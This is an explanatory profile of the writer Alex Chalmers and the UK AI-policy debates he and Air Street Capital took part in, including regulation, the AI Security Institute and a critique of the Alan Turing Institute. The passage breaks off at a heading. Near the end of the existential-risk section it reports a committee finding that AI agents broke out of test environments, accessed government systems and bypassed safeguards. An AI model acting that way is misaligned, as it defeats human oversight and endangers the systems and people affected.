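# Alex Chalmers's career and writing on UK technology and AI policy

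## Career, from Air Street Capital to the Cosmos Institute

Alex Chalmers is a writer on technology, finance and public policy. Much of his work concerns how the British state handles new technology, especially artificial intelligence and nuclear power. He was a Venture Fellow at the investment firm Air Street Capital in 2023 and 2024, then an editor at the magazine Works in Progress. By mid-2026 he was a staff writer at the Cosmos Institute, which funds and publishes work on AI and philosophy. He also writes a newsletter, Chalmermagne. His articles include a long critique of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and several histories of nuclear power.

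The public record of Chalmers's career is thin, consisting mostly of one-line biographies at the foot of articles. Few of these biographies are dated, so for some posts we know that he held them by a certain date but not when he started. Other people share his name, and their histories can be mistaken for his.

### Air Street Capital

Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm that raises money from large institutions and uses it to buy stakes in young companies, all of them built around AI. Its founder, Nathan Benaich, has a doctorate in cancer biology from Cambridge. According to MIT Technology Review, his investments include the video-generation company Synthesia and the protein-design company Profluent. Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised on Air Street's third fund, put that fund at more than $232 million, compared with $121 million for the second in 2022. The law firm also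 understood Air Street to be the largest "solo GP" firm in Europe, meaning that one general partner runs the fund and chooses its investments, whereas most firms have several.

Air Street Capital is a very small firm. Its team page lists Benaich as the only member of investment staff, alongside one adviser on legal matters and operations. The page also lists four former Venture Fellows, including Chalmers, whose entry gives the dates "'23-24" and the description "Independent research and writing".

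Those words most likely describe what Chalmers did after leaving Air Street rather than the fellowship itself, because the entries for other fellows list jobs they went on to elsewhere. Corina Gurau appears as a member of technical staff at Runway ML, an AI video company, and Nitarshan Rajkumar as a co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute. Air Street does not set out what a Venture Fellow's duties were, and the available biographies do not cover how Chalmers came to the firm or what he did before 2023.

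The earliest dated record of Chalmers at Air Street Capital is an acknowledgement in *State of AI Report 2023*, published on 12 October 2023. Benaich publishes the report every autumn. It covers research, industry, politics and safety, and outside practitioners review it, according to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* page. Benaich's usual co-author, the investor Ian Hogarth, did not co-write the 2023 edition because the government had seconded him to chair its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute. Benaich (2023) called the work a team effort and thanked Othmane Sebbouh, Gurau and Chalmers, "without whom the report wouldn't have been possible this year".

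That credit is generous but unspecific. Benaich did not divide the report up by contributor, so assigning Chalmers the politics chapter because he later wrote about politics would be a guess. On the web page for the following year's edition, *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), Benaich listed himself and Air Street Capital as authors and thanked no one by name. The text of that page looks back on the edition from a later date, so the lack of a name is weak evidence about who worked on it. The series has continued without Chalmers's name attached to it. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) introduced the ninth edition as "a labor of love" of nearly a decade.

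Chalmers was very probably still representing Air Street on policy some months into 2024. At the end of July that year, the technology secretary asked Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, to draw up a plan for using AI to raise growth and productivity. Air Street sent Clifford a set of recommendations, and wrote in the introduction to Air Street Press' *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition* that "Alex attended a roundtable at 10 Downing Street". It gave no surname, but Chalmers is the only Alex on the firm's team page.

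### Writing for an investor

That submission appeared in Air Street Press, the firm's own publication, which started in early 2024 to bring together material previously spread over a blog and separate feeds. Subscribers receive news about the firm's portfolio companies, analysis of AI, a monthly guide to the field, notices of meet-ups, the State of AI Report, and a series called "European Dynamism" about the culture and institutions that entrepreneurs need. The launch post lists "campaigning for policy change" among the firm's activities since its earliest days.

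Air Street Press's 2023 *Sitemap* includes an essay against inviting China to that year's AI safety summit in Britain, an account of an appearance at the House of Lords, and a piece on why government investment in technology delivers so little. The 2024 *Sitemap* includes "The Case for Open Source AI", "California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster" and "Copyright is the wrong hill to die on", alongside announcements of new investments and of speakers at the firm's conference.

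This mixture separates an investor's publication from a newspaper or a think tank. A newspaper is supposed to keep its owner's business interests out of the newsroom, and it usually names the reporter on a story. A think tank exists to influence policy, generally on donors' money, and its reports tend to have named authors whom critics can question. Air Street Press belongs to a company whose returns depend on AI businesses doing well, and some of the policies it asks for would affect the company itself. For example, Air Street is run by a solo general partner, and its 2024 submission complained that the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that puts public money into venture funds, would not back such managers. The submission proposed a programme that would. It also asked for lighter compliance rules for small venture funds, putting the cost of compliance at £100,000 a year in Britain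 against $30,000 in the United States.

Air Street is an interested party, which matters when reading its essays, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong. An investor who has dealt with the rules may well know more about their costs than a newspaper columnist does. Air Street also published its submission in full and under its own name, which many lobbyists don't do.

It is unknown how much of this material Chalmers wrote. The launch post is signed "team Air Street". The essays are generally written as "we", as in Air Street Press's 2024 assessment of Chinese AI, which refers to "our concerns about the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions". The indexes give titles without authors. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists the publication's writers as Benaich and a house account also called Air Street Press. The podcast edition, *Air Street Press*, is in Benaich's name too. Chalmers has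 no public byline in any of these.

Air Street's essays from these years should be attributed to the firm rather than to Chalmers, though he may have written some of them. "How not to build a drone", which Air Street ran in late 2024, has a similar title to his critique of the Turing, "How not to build an AI Institute", which was in circulation the following May. The firm also had only one investor and a handful of fellows, so few people were available to write several essays a month. But a house style can predate or outlast any one writer, and Benaich writes a good deal himself. Chalmers can be credited with a share in the 2023 report, and he very likely had a seat at the Downing Street roundtable.

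### Chalmermagne

After Air Street, Chalmers wrote *Chalmermagne*, a Substack newsletter that is clearly his own work. The directory Reletter gives its motto as "Systems, markets, technology" and lists 21 issues, all free to read. Reletter classes it as a weekly, but 21 issues in about two years is roughly one every five weeks.

Reletter lists the newsletter as having begun "2 years ago" and an issue about President Trump's visit to Britain as "a year" old. That state visit took place in September 2025, so the newsletter probably began around late 2024, give or take several months, and the most recent issue listed dates from about the middle of 2026. In that issue, Chalmers criticised a plan by Peter Kyle, by then the business secretary, for the government to buy "aggressive" stakes in fast-growing private companies. Other recent issues cover Barnsley's designation as Britain's first "Tech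 Town" and the case for nuclear power. Nearly every issue discusses something the British government has announced and why Chalmers expects it to disappoint.

The newsletter covers a period for which there is no record of who, if anyone, was paying Chalmers. By May 2025 the Turing essay had found enough readers for the blogger Alec Muffett (2025) to repost its opening in *How not to build an AI Institute*. Chalmers may have been self-employed between the fellowship and his next post. Air Street's phrase "independent research and writing" would fit that, and no biography contradicts it, but there is no firmer evidence.

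### Works in Progress

By the summer of 2025, Chalmers was an editor at Works in Progress. UnHerd (2025), a British comment site, gave him that title in a note below his 14 August article on the troubles of the Turing, which also said he writes Chalmermagne. It is unclear when he joined the magazine. Works in Progress, in an undated biography, describes him as an editor "focused on AI and energy".

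Works in Progress publishes long essays about how technologies, institutions and cities improve or fail to improve. Its subjects include Japanese railways, the drug colchicine, how Alberta keeps out rats, and why Hong Kong leaves buildable land undeveloped. Many of the essays draw lessons for governments from a historical success or failure.

Chalmers's author entry at Works in Progress lists eight items. Four concern nuclear power or the regulation of radiation, and he co-wrote one of those with Ben Southwood, a founding editor of the magazine. A fifth is about how London went from fifty separate electricity systems to a grid. The others are an article on Airbus as a successful industrial policy, one on recycling, and a review of *Armies of Sand*, Kenneth Pollack's book on Arab militaries. None is about AI, although his brief as an editor covered both AI and energy. He may have handled the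 AI side by editing other people's work. His own writing on AI in this period appeared in UnHerd and his newsletter.

### The Cosmos Institute

By June 2026, the same author entry listed Chalmers as a staff writer for the Cosmos Institute and a former editor of the magazine. This entry is newer than the biography that gave his focus as AI and energy, and no later biography replaces it.

Brendan McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, which says it backs "founders and researchers building the institutions that help us author our own lives". It runs fellowships, holds seminars with partners such as Oxford University and the Aspen Institute, and publishes weekly essays on AI and philosophy. It also makes grants, from about $1,000 to upwards of $10,000, to people building AI prototypes that serve truth-seeking, human autonomy or decentralisation. The institute is committed to a philosophy of how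 AI should develop, whereas Air Street's commitments are investments in the companies developing it. Chalmers also writes for the institute under his own name.

Chalmers's earliest article on the Cosmos Institute's home page, *AI won't fix central planning*, is dated 13 March 2026. It argues against the idea that AI could run a planned economy, which fits the institute's aims, since decentralisation is one of them. The byline does not show when he joined the staff, because the institute also publishes guest essays. He therefore moved from Works in Progress sometime between August 2025 and June 2026, perhaps by March. The two organisations share contributors. Harry Law, the institute's principal researcher, has also written for Works in Progress, on the decline of the European apartment city. Chalmers seems to have kept Chalmermagne going throughout, since biographies from before and after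 the move mention it.

### The public bodies in his writing

Chalmers and Air Street repeatedly mention four British institutions in their writing on AI. The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") was founded in 2015 with five universities. Most of its public money comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of several research councils that distribute government funds to scientists. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees those councils and sets their strategy. The AI Security Institute, a separate body inside government, tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ministers set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Rajkumar, a former Air Street fellow, helped to found it.

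## Air Street's case for light regulation of AI

Air Street Press' *Staying the course*, published on 17 August 2023, defended what ministers called their "pro-innovation" approach to AI, at a time when they seemed to be moving away from it. Britain had no AI law. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, ministers had told existing regulators to deal with how people use AI, and left its development alone. But the mood was changing by that summer. Prominent researchers had signed letters warning of human extinction, the EU was working on a sweeping AI Act, and the British government was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety that November. The AI minister had written to The Economist to deny that Britain's approach was "light-touch", a term the magazine had borrowed from the government.

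The essay has no byline, and the evidence doesn't settle whether Chalmers wrote it. In Air Street Press' *2023 review*, Benaich wrote that he had hired Chalmers that August from Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, to lead the firm's work on policy and strategic communications. Writing a defence of the government's AI policy would fit that job. However, the essay appeared the month Chalmers arrived, and Benaich, who had campaigned on technology policy since 2021, called it "our defense" without naming an author. Chalmers probably contributed to the essay, but its arguments are Air Street's.

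### The argument from context

Air Street Press began by arguing that the purpose of regulation can't be to reduce the chance of harm to zero, because societies allow many dangerous products whose benefits are worth the risk. It said regulators have to weigh the harm a rule prevents against the rule's drawbacks.

Air Street's argument also relied on AI being a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across most of the economy, like electricity or computing. Most people in the debate agreed that it was, but Air Street thought Britain was unusual in acting on this. The same model might help a doctor read a scan or a bank assess a loan, so the risks depend largely on the setting, and some settings are far riskier than others. On this view, the best people to regulate AI in a given setting are those who already understand that setting.

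Britain already has specialist regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency sets standards for medical devices. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, has investigated facial recognition. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which firms can try out new products under supervision, and Air Street Press credited it with helping a generation of financial technology companies. Leaving AI to bodies like these is called sectoral regulation. The alternative is a single AI law, usually with its own regulator. The government planned a central monitoring function for risks that no single body would notice. It had also put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, to work on the safety of large models that companies adapt to many uses.

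Air Street's main precedent was the personal computer. Britain never created a government office for the PC or passed a general computing law. It extended existing consumer standards to cover computers, and Parliament passed laws to deal with specific problems as they arose. The Computer Misuse Act, for example, made hacking a crime. In Air Street's view, gaps in the rules are normal, and legislators fill them as they find them.

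The firm also accused its opponents of comparing real markets with ideal regulators. It argued that anyone who fears the government's monitoring unit will lack money or a clear remit should have the same fear about a new AI regulator. It added that many supposed "AI harms" were old complaints about social media or health apps, which should be addressed through better rules for those products.

These points are good, but Air Street's comparison with the planning system is weaker. Air Street blamed Britain's shortages of housing and laboratory space on assessments that run to tens of thousands of pages and on endless consultations and legal challenges, and saw the same traits beginning to appear in technology regulation. But the planning system covers almost everyone who wants to build anything. A law for a handful of AI developers could have many other flaws without creating the same procedural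 burden.

### Three objections to the EU AI Act

The EU had chosen a single law that sorts uses of AI by risk. Officials prepared the original text in 2019 and 2020, before the boom in foundation models, so it left those models out. Legislators added them late and, in Air Street Press' view, carelessly. The law now had separate rules for uses of AI and for a type of technology, and many developers would have to comply with both sets. The EU had been lucky that its slow process left time for the change, and might not be so lucky with the next breakthrough.

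Air Street also doubted that the new authorities would have enough expertise. The European Parliament's draft required each member state to designate one market surveillance authority, which the firm took to mean a dedicated AI regulator. Decisions about AI in medicine would then move away from the agencies that understand medicine. The new bodies could poach staff from the old ones, but the supply of experts in medical devices is limited.

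Air Street's last objection was that the Act would entrench big companies, as it believed the EU's data protection law, GDPR, had already done. A large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a non-profit group that releases an open-source model for anyone to download and modify.

### What Air Street conceded

Air Street Press thought the British system still needed work. It argued that regulators facing AI for the first time would need expert advice from people without a stake in the outcome. Neither companies nor campaign groups could provide that, so the government would have to hire its own experts and rethink what it pays technical staff. As an example, it pointed to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which ministers had exempted from civil service pay scales. Air Street also thought the treatment of liability in the policy white paper, meaning who pays when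 an AI system causes harm, was too optimistic, and it warned that regulators might take inconsistent positions. It accepted that more capable AI might one day need tighter rules.

Air Street disclosed that, as an investor in AI companies, it was "sceptical of the most pessimistic narratives" and that this had shaped its argument. The disclosure is welcome but a little narrow. It covers the firm's doubts about catastrophe but not its more direct interest in compliance costs, which the companies it invests in would have to pay.

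### The case for a law

In the essay, Air Street Press praised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, for getting Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give officials early access to their strongest models "without having to pass a single sentence of legislation". As Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted at the time of the summit, Sunak spoke about existential risk but kept his business-friendly approach, and set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

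People who want a law now mainly criticise that voluntary access. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, makes the fullest case in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written in mid-2026. The AI Security Institute can't force a company to hand over a model. If it finds something dangerous, it can advise the developer and warn ministers, but it can't make anyone act. Companies cooperate partly because they get a free and useful service. Ritchie expects this incentive to weaken as models become more dangerous, because a company that learns of a new risk from the institute could face negligence claims over it. Members of Parliament from three parties reached a similar conclusion in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They admired the institute's work, but found that voluntary cooperation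 doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

Ritchie also responds to the argument from context, arguing that some dangers come with the model, whoever is using it. If a model makes it easier to hack a bank or build a biological weapon, only its developer can fix that, and no regulator of medicines or finance has authority over the developer. A single rule can also be cheaper, because the government could ask a few developers to make their models resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) instead of asking thousands of businesses that use those models but can't change them. We regulate cars both ways, with rules for drivers and a requirement that manufacturers fit seat belts.

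Air Street had itself moved some way towards this view. In November 2023 Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral objected to the EU's plans, arguing in a remark quoted by Willison that nobody regulates the programming language C because criminals can write malware in it. In *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, published by Air Street Press in June 2024, the firm called this kind of argument true "to an extent" but less robust than it sounds. Governments regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards as technologies, whatever people use them for. The comparison with C has also become harder to defend now that Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of security holes, which a programming language doesn't look for. Ritchie also points out that American executives decided which businesses could use Mythos first.

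There are also serious objections to a law. Companies might tell the institute less if they thought a regulator would use it against them. Ritchie accepts this and proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share, as in financial services. Companies might also keep their best models out of Britain. Ritchie thinks a regulator would improve Britain's bargaining position, but that is a guess about how a few American firms would treat a medium-sized market.

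Sectoral regulation still seems right for most everyday uses of AI, but it does not deal well with the few models whose dangers do not fall within any sector. Air Street's precedent supports the case for stricter regulation, because Parliament did pass the Computer Misuse Act once there was a real problem. In 2023 Air Street could fairly say that the worst dangers were hypothetical, but that is much harder to say after Mythos.

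### British and EU law in late 2026

Britain still has no law on frontier AI, the most capable models. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing them. Two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no legal power to obtain models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

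In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. By December, the government had decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a law at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to establish common standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 7 December, Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had told the BBC a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

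Ministers may acquire some powers by another route. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The bill had not passed by the end of November, and the Prime Minister's Office's summary of it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not mention the clause. If the clause becomes law, Britain will have replaced voluntary access with a legal power without passing a dedicated AI law.

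So Britain did keep its policy, although not for Air Street's reasons. Air Street thought the policy was the best one available, while Reynolds's point is closer to saying that Britain couldn't adopt a different one alone. Some of the essay's other judgements have held up well. Air Street wanted Britain to support the testing of models, and the AI Security Institute now has an international reputation for it. Air Street was also right to worry about liability, since weak liability and redress is one of the ten gaps the committee identified. Its confidence that the existing framework could handle new risks looks less justified, because the institute is good at finding those risks but its findings don't give anyone the authority to respond.

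The EU AI Act became law in 2024, with rules for foundation models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This somewhat weakens Air Street's worry about expertise, because reports on these models go to one central office. LawAI also finds the scope of the duty legally uncertain, which fits Air Street's complaint about careless drafting.

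Air Street's prediction about competition depended on a draft of the AI Act that later changed. Air Street Press reported in 2024 that Mistral had lobbied hard and the EU had modified some of the worst provisions for open-source models. The firm also changed its account of GDPR. In 2023 it wrote that big technology companies had welcomed the law, but a year later it wrote that they would have killed it if they could, and that any advantage over smaller rivals probably wasn't worth the legal bills and fines. The second account is more believable, and it weakens the use of GDPR as a warning about the AI Act.

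### The state as a customer

A few weeks before the summit essay, Air Street published "The AI Fairy, the Unicorn Kingdom, and the need for real talk". It also has no byline, but the evidence for Chalmers's authorship is stronger. The opening mentions that "Alex" had recently attended a Tony Blair Institute conference, and a later passage quotes "Nathan" in the third person, which Benaich would be unlikely to do if he were writing alone.

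The "AI Fairy" is the belief that AI will repair public services at little cost or effort. Air Street responded by describing the outdated systems AI would have to work with. Many doctors' surgeries still kept paper records. DeepMind began working with the National Health Service in 2015 but soon put its research plans aside, because staff who relied on pagers and fax machines needed something much simpler first. Air Street wanted more public investment and purchasing rules that would let young companies compete with established suppliers. Start-ups selling to the health service had no central portal and had to win over individual hospital trusts.

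Air Street wanted the state to write fewer rules for AI but also to spend more on it, so its case was not simply for less government. As an investor in AI start-ups, it would gain from both, but that doesn't affect whether its account of the health service's computers is accurate.

### California's bill

The June 2024 essay, also without a byline, concerned SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties and liability on developers of large models. Air Street Press objected that the bill covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 computing operations in 2024. The firm argued that computing power does not guarantee performance, so if a company trained a large model badly, much smaller models could match it and might then fall under the law. It also objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models,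 and would have to show that a model could not make it easier to cause $500 million of damage. The firm doubted that a search engine or a good library could pass that test.

More of the essay criticised Air Street's own side, the bill's opponents. They had spent their time on the social network X, where few policymakers were listening, and had accused safety campaigners of helping big companies to capture the regulators. Air Street thought this accusation was too complicated to persuade anyone and didn't fit the facts, since the big companies hadn't lobbied for the bill. It advised opponents to answer the strongest safety arguments in good faith and to offer alternatives, because stopping all regulation was impossible.

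Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the bill, recorded in Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, matched that advice. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. Day (2025) criticised it in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* for adding to a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 regulates the models themselves, concentrating on transparency, and Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic, which builds such models, backed its requirements.

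### Existential risk

By January 2025, Air Street thought the debate over whether AI might wipe out humanity had cooled. Air Street Press's *Vibe shifts* also has no byline, and Chalmers's fellowship had probably ended by the time it came out.

The firm gave several reasons for the change. Governments now took safety seriously, and the leading companies were submitting their most powerful models to the British institute or its American counterpart before release. Much of the published safety research relied on convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. The danger of AI-assisted biological weapons was still "more hypothetical than real". AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were too brittle for most of the sophisticated misuse people had feared. Companies also had commercial and political reasons to sound less alarmed, with Donald Trump about to return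 to the White House.

This was a reasonable description of early 2025, and Air Street did warn that people tend to underestimate technology's long-term effects. But several of its reasons depended on what AI couldn't yet do, and those soon went out of date. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office added that AI tools had probably enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

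Burnham wants other countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly, and independent experts check their work. Air Street's praise for the institute now looks better justified than its optimism about the risks, as the institute's experts were among those who briefed Burnham. But Burnham was still asking companies to be open about their models and offering them the institute's help with testing, much as Sunak had three years earlier.

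## Why Chalmers thinks the Alan Turing Institute failed

Ministers set up the AI Security Institute as a separate body in 2023, when the Alan Turing Institute was already eight years old. In "How not to build an AI Institute", Chalmers tried to explain how the Turing had come to matter so little. The essay was on Chalmermagne by 2 April 2025, and Muffett later reposted it.

At the time, the Turing planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects and was considering job cuts, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. The previous December, scores of staff had written a letter saying they had lost confidence in its leaders.

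Chalmers interviewed current and former Turing staff, academics, civil servants and people who work in research funding, and named none of them. Anonymous insiders can describe how an organisation really works, and staff who feared for their jobs had good reason to stay anonymous. But readers can't tell how many people Chalmers spoke to or whether they had grudges, and with staff in open revolt, unhappy sources would have been easy to find. The essay also uses public documents and figures for the money that passed between the institute and its universities, which are stronger evidence than the interviews.

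### A vague purpose and five owners

Chalmers traced the institute's problems to 2014, when "big data" was in fashion. George Osborne, then chancellor, promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute named after Alan Turing. The official announcement covered working with other big-data projects and attracting talent and investment, but gave the institute no particular problem to solve.

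This made it easy for ministers to add more jobs. Before the institute opened, the government announced plans for it to fund financial technology projects too. The institute gained a data ethics group after a parliamentary committee's 2016 report, and the government added AI to its remit in 2017. Chalmers calls this habit "everythingism", a word his friend Joe Hill coined for the belief that every policy can serve every other policy goal without any real drawback.

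EPSRC then handed the institute to universities, choosing Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick from more than 20 applicants. A senior academic told Chalmers that the research council wanted an institute without the long-term responsibility of funding and governing one. The five founders took most of the board seats, with veto rights.

The researchers mostly belonged to the universities too. Academics who became Turing fellows kept their main jobs and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. One former employee described the fellows as "a set of sole traders" and said that some treated the place as "a fancy coffee room". Chalmers thought an institute staffed this way could not build a research culture or lasting skills of its own.

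### The money in 2019

According to Chalmers, each partner university had a liaison director whose real job was to win as much Turing money as possible for their own university. The essay's clearest example is from 2019, after newer universities had joined the founders.

| | Paid in | Received in grants | Received per £1 paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five founding universities | £5 million | £9.8 million | £1.96 |
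| Newer partners | £8 million | under £4 million | under 50p |

The founders received £4.8 million more than they paid, while the newer partners received at least £4 million less than they paid. Since the founders also controlled the board, this looks like a conflict of interest, and one of Chalmers's sources called it that.

Chalmers's word "profit" is harder to defend, because a university that receives a grant has to do the research it funds. Chalmers also says that research councils typically cover only 80% of a project's cost. If the Turing's grants worked the same way, £9.8 million would have supported about £12 million of research, and the founders would have had to cover the difference. The founders may also have won more because they had more researchers in the field. The figure is for 2019 alone, and Chalmers notes that the founders at first paid in more than they got back.

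Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who was involved with the Turing from July 2014, before it opened, doubts that money drove the universities' behaviour. In *Ten Years of Turing*, Crowcroft (2025) recalled that the institute couldn't control its competing partners because the sums on offer were too small, so the incentives were "mostly reputational". Both accounts could be true, since a university might fight hard for a grant and still not change its plans to get one.

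Chalmers thought the universities' demand for returns also pushed the Turing into consultancy. The institute forecast demand for flights with British Airways, looked for telecoms fraud with Accenture and improved recommendations of Android games for Samsung. Chalmers asked why a national institute was doing this work when companies could pay academics or consultants directly, but did not question the work's quality. Public money and cheap academic labour let the Turing undercut commercial rivals.

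### Missing language models

The essay's most serious charge is that Britain's national AI institute overlooked the most important development in AI. Chalmers says that senior British computer scientists had made their names in older approaches, such as symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Many doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would keep improving as companies built bigger models. Meanwhile, some of the institute's managers wanted to lead the public debate, and its work from 2018 leaned towards ethics and responsibility. One former employee said the institute saw itself as "the police officer, not the innovator".

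Chalmers accepts that bias in AI does real harm but wanted the institute to build remedies. The Vector Institute in Toronto built an open-source tool that finds and corrects bias in training data, whereas the Turing built a closed-source tool for Accenture that identified bias.

Chalmers claims in the essay that the Turing's output did not mention language models until early 2023. This claim covers several hundred projects, and he doesn't explain how to check it. The Turing's strategy is better evidence. It came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and by his count it mentions large language models once in 66 pages.

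Senior researchers at the Turing replied that these models had surprised everyone. Chalmers answered that newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and that Benaich and Hogarth had written about language models in that year's State of AI Report. This coverage shows that the models were publicly known, but the essay does not mention that Chalmers had worked for Benaich and helped with a later edition of the report.

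Chalmers got one example wrong. In January 2025 Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor and former director of foundational AI research at the Turing, said he hadn't heard of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model was then causing a sensation. Chalmers presented this as a failure by the institute's most senior AI researcher, but Wooldridge had left the previous summer. The Turing's website still listed him, and Chalmers added a correction on 2 April. Wooldridge's dismissive remarks about language models in 2023, when he worked at the institute, still support Chalmers's criticism.

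Crowcroft says that about a decade ago, Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first large language model because of the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of web pages. The model might not have been the first. But if his account is right, at least some researchers at the partner universities saw the possibility and lacked a funder willing to pay for the storage, which complicates the picture of academics who couldn't see what was coming.

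### Why the universities got the job

Chalmers thinks EPSRC's choice of universities reflected long-standing British practice. Universities have historically received 80% of Britain's non-business research spending, compared with 40–60% in many comparable countries. From the 1980s, governments favoured universities over public laboratories, and Tony Blair's government closed and partly privatised the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, then the state's largest research body.

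The rules for grants strengthened the trend. Grants usually cover only part of the cost, so recipients need another source of income. Universities have international student fees and a block grant of £2 billion a year, which independent laboratories lack. Chalmers argues that by 2014 only universities were big enough to take on a national institute.

Chalmers thought UKRI repeated the mistake in 2023, when it gave £31 million to Responsible AI, a coalition led by Southampton University. The money came from a fund for developing new technology and getting people to use it. Responsible AI spent some of it on work about ethics guidelines, music to keep tired drivers awake, and whether citizens should have personal carbon budgets.

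This explains well why universities ended up in charge. It explains less convincingly why Britain's public researchers missed language models, because Chalmers compares them with companies, namely Google DeepMind and the American labs. A government laboratory might have missed them too. Chalmers also praises University College London's Gatsby Unit, where DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did his doctorate. A philanthropist paid for the unit, which suggests that the terms of the funding may matter more than whether a university receives it.

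### CETaS and the AI Security Institute

Chalmers exempted the Turing's defence and security programme from his criticism. The programme has its own staff and research agenda and close ties to the intelligence agencies. Its best-known part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), launched in 2022. CETaS advised on linking the British and South Korean semiconductor industries. It also found that AI-generated disinformation had little effect on elections, at a time when many people assumed the opposite. A security researcher at Google DeepMind called it "the best bit of Turing". Chalmers wrote that if the government reconsidered the institute, there would be a strong case for keeping CETaS, perhaps as a sister organisation to the AI Security Institute.

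Chalmers said it was no coincidence that CETaS, the best part of the Turing, was also its least academic. That may explain its success, but CETaS also had a clear purpose and users who wanted its work, which Chalmers says the rest of the institute lacked. One good programme isn't enough evidence to tell which of these differences mattered.

In the essay, Chalmers welcomes the AI Security Institute as a sign that "academia's grip is being broken". He argues that ministers were unhappy with the universities' advice and wanted to be closer to the companies building the most advanced models. Chalmers was again close to the subject, since Hogarth and Rajkumar, who had helped to create the institute, were both from Air Street's circle.

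Chalmers then accused senior academics of dismissing AI safety research without engaging with it. Wendy Hall, a former chair of the government's AI Council, had condemned a "tech bro takeover" of policy. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote an early British policy on AI ethics, had called AI safety "transhumanist nonsense". Neil Lawrence, who holds a professorship sponsored by DeepMind, thought the government's discussion of human-level AI was "appalling". Chalmers accepted that people can reasonably dispute particular claims about safety or existential risk, but said senior academics had treated the whole field as ideologically suspect.

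Bryson's remark fits that description. Hall's and Lawrence's fit it less well, because Hall was objecting to who had influence over policy and Lawrence to how ministers talked about big technology companies. Three short quotations can't show that these academics had ignored the research, and Chalmers does not discuss their longer work.

### What the funder's review found

Chalmers called the official review of the Turing "politely scathing". An independent panel carried out the review in 2023, and EPSRC published it as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). It supports much of his essay's account of governance. Every board member had a veto, which made change slow. The panel found the vetoes hard to justify now that the founding universities no longer paid towards core funding. It also struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core grant of about £15 million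 a year. It told research councils not to reuse the Turing's original model without understanding the consequences.

The panel was much more positive about the research, finding strong evidence of high-quality work. Its examples included a project with air traffic controllers to test an AI system that can manage a section of airspace. It called the Turing's guidance on AI for policymakers "a significant achievement", though Chalmers found this sort of work banal. It liked the new strategy's aims but complained that nobody had explained how the institute would achieve them. It recommended five more years of funding, on condition that the Turing reformed its governance and produced proper plans. Three of the panel's seven members worked at universities, which Chalmers might object to, but two others came from the Ministry of Defence.

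The two accounts also differ on Covid. A former government insider told Chalmers that the Turing took 18 months over an analysis that a competent team could have finished in one month. Officials told EPSRC's panel that the institute couldn't always work fast enough, but the panel praised a laboratory that the Turing ran with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about the pandemic. The insider may well have accurately described a case that wasn't typical.

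The panel also blamed EPSRC, which had recently been funding the Turing one year at a time, making long-term planning risky. Chalmers's essay leaves this out. The essay may also have been out of date on the vetoes, which it described in the present tense. A year earlier, in March 2024, the institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, had written that the institute had significantly updated its constitution to meet the review's demands, though Innes did not mention vetoes specifically.

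### "Asset stripping"

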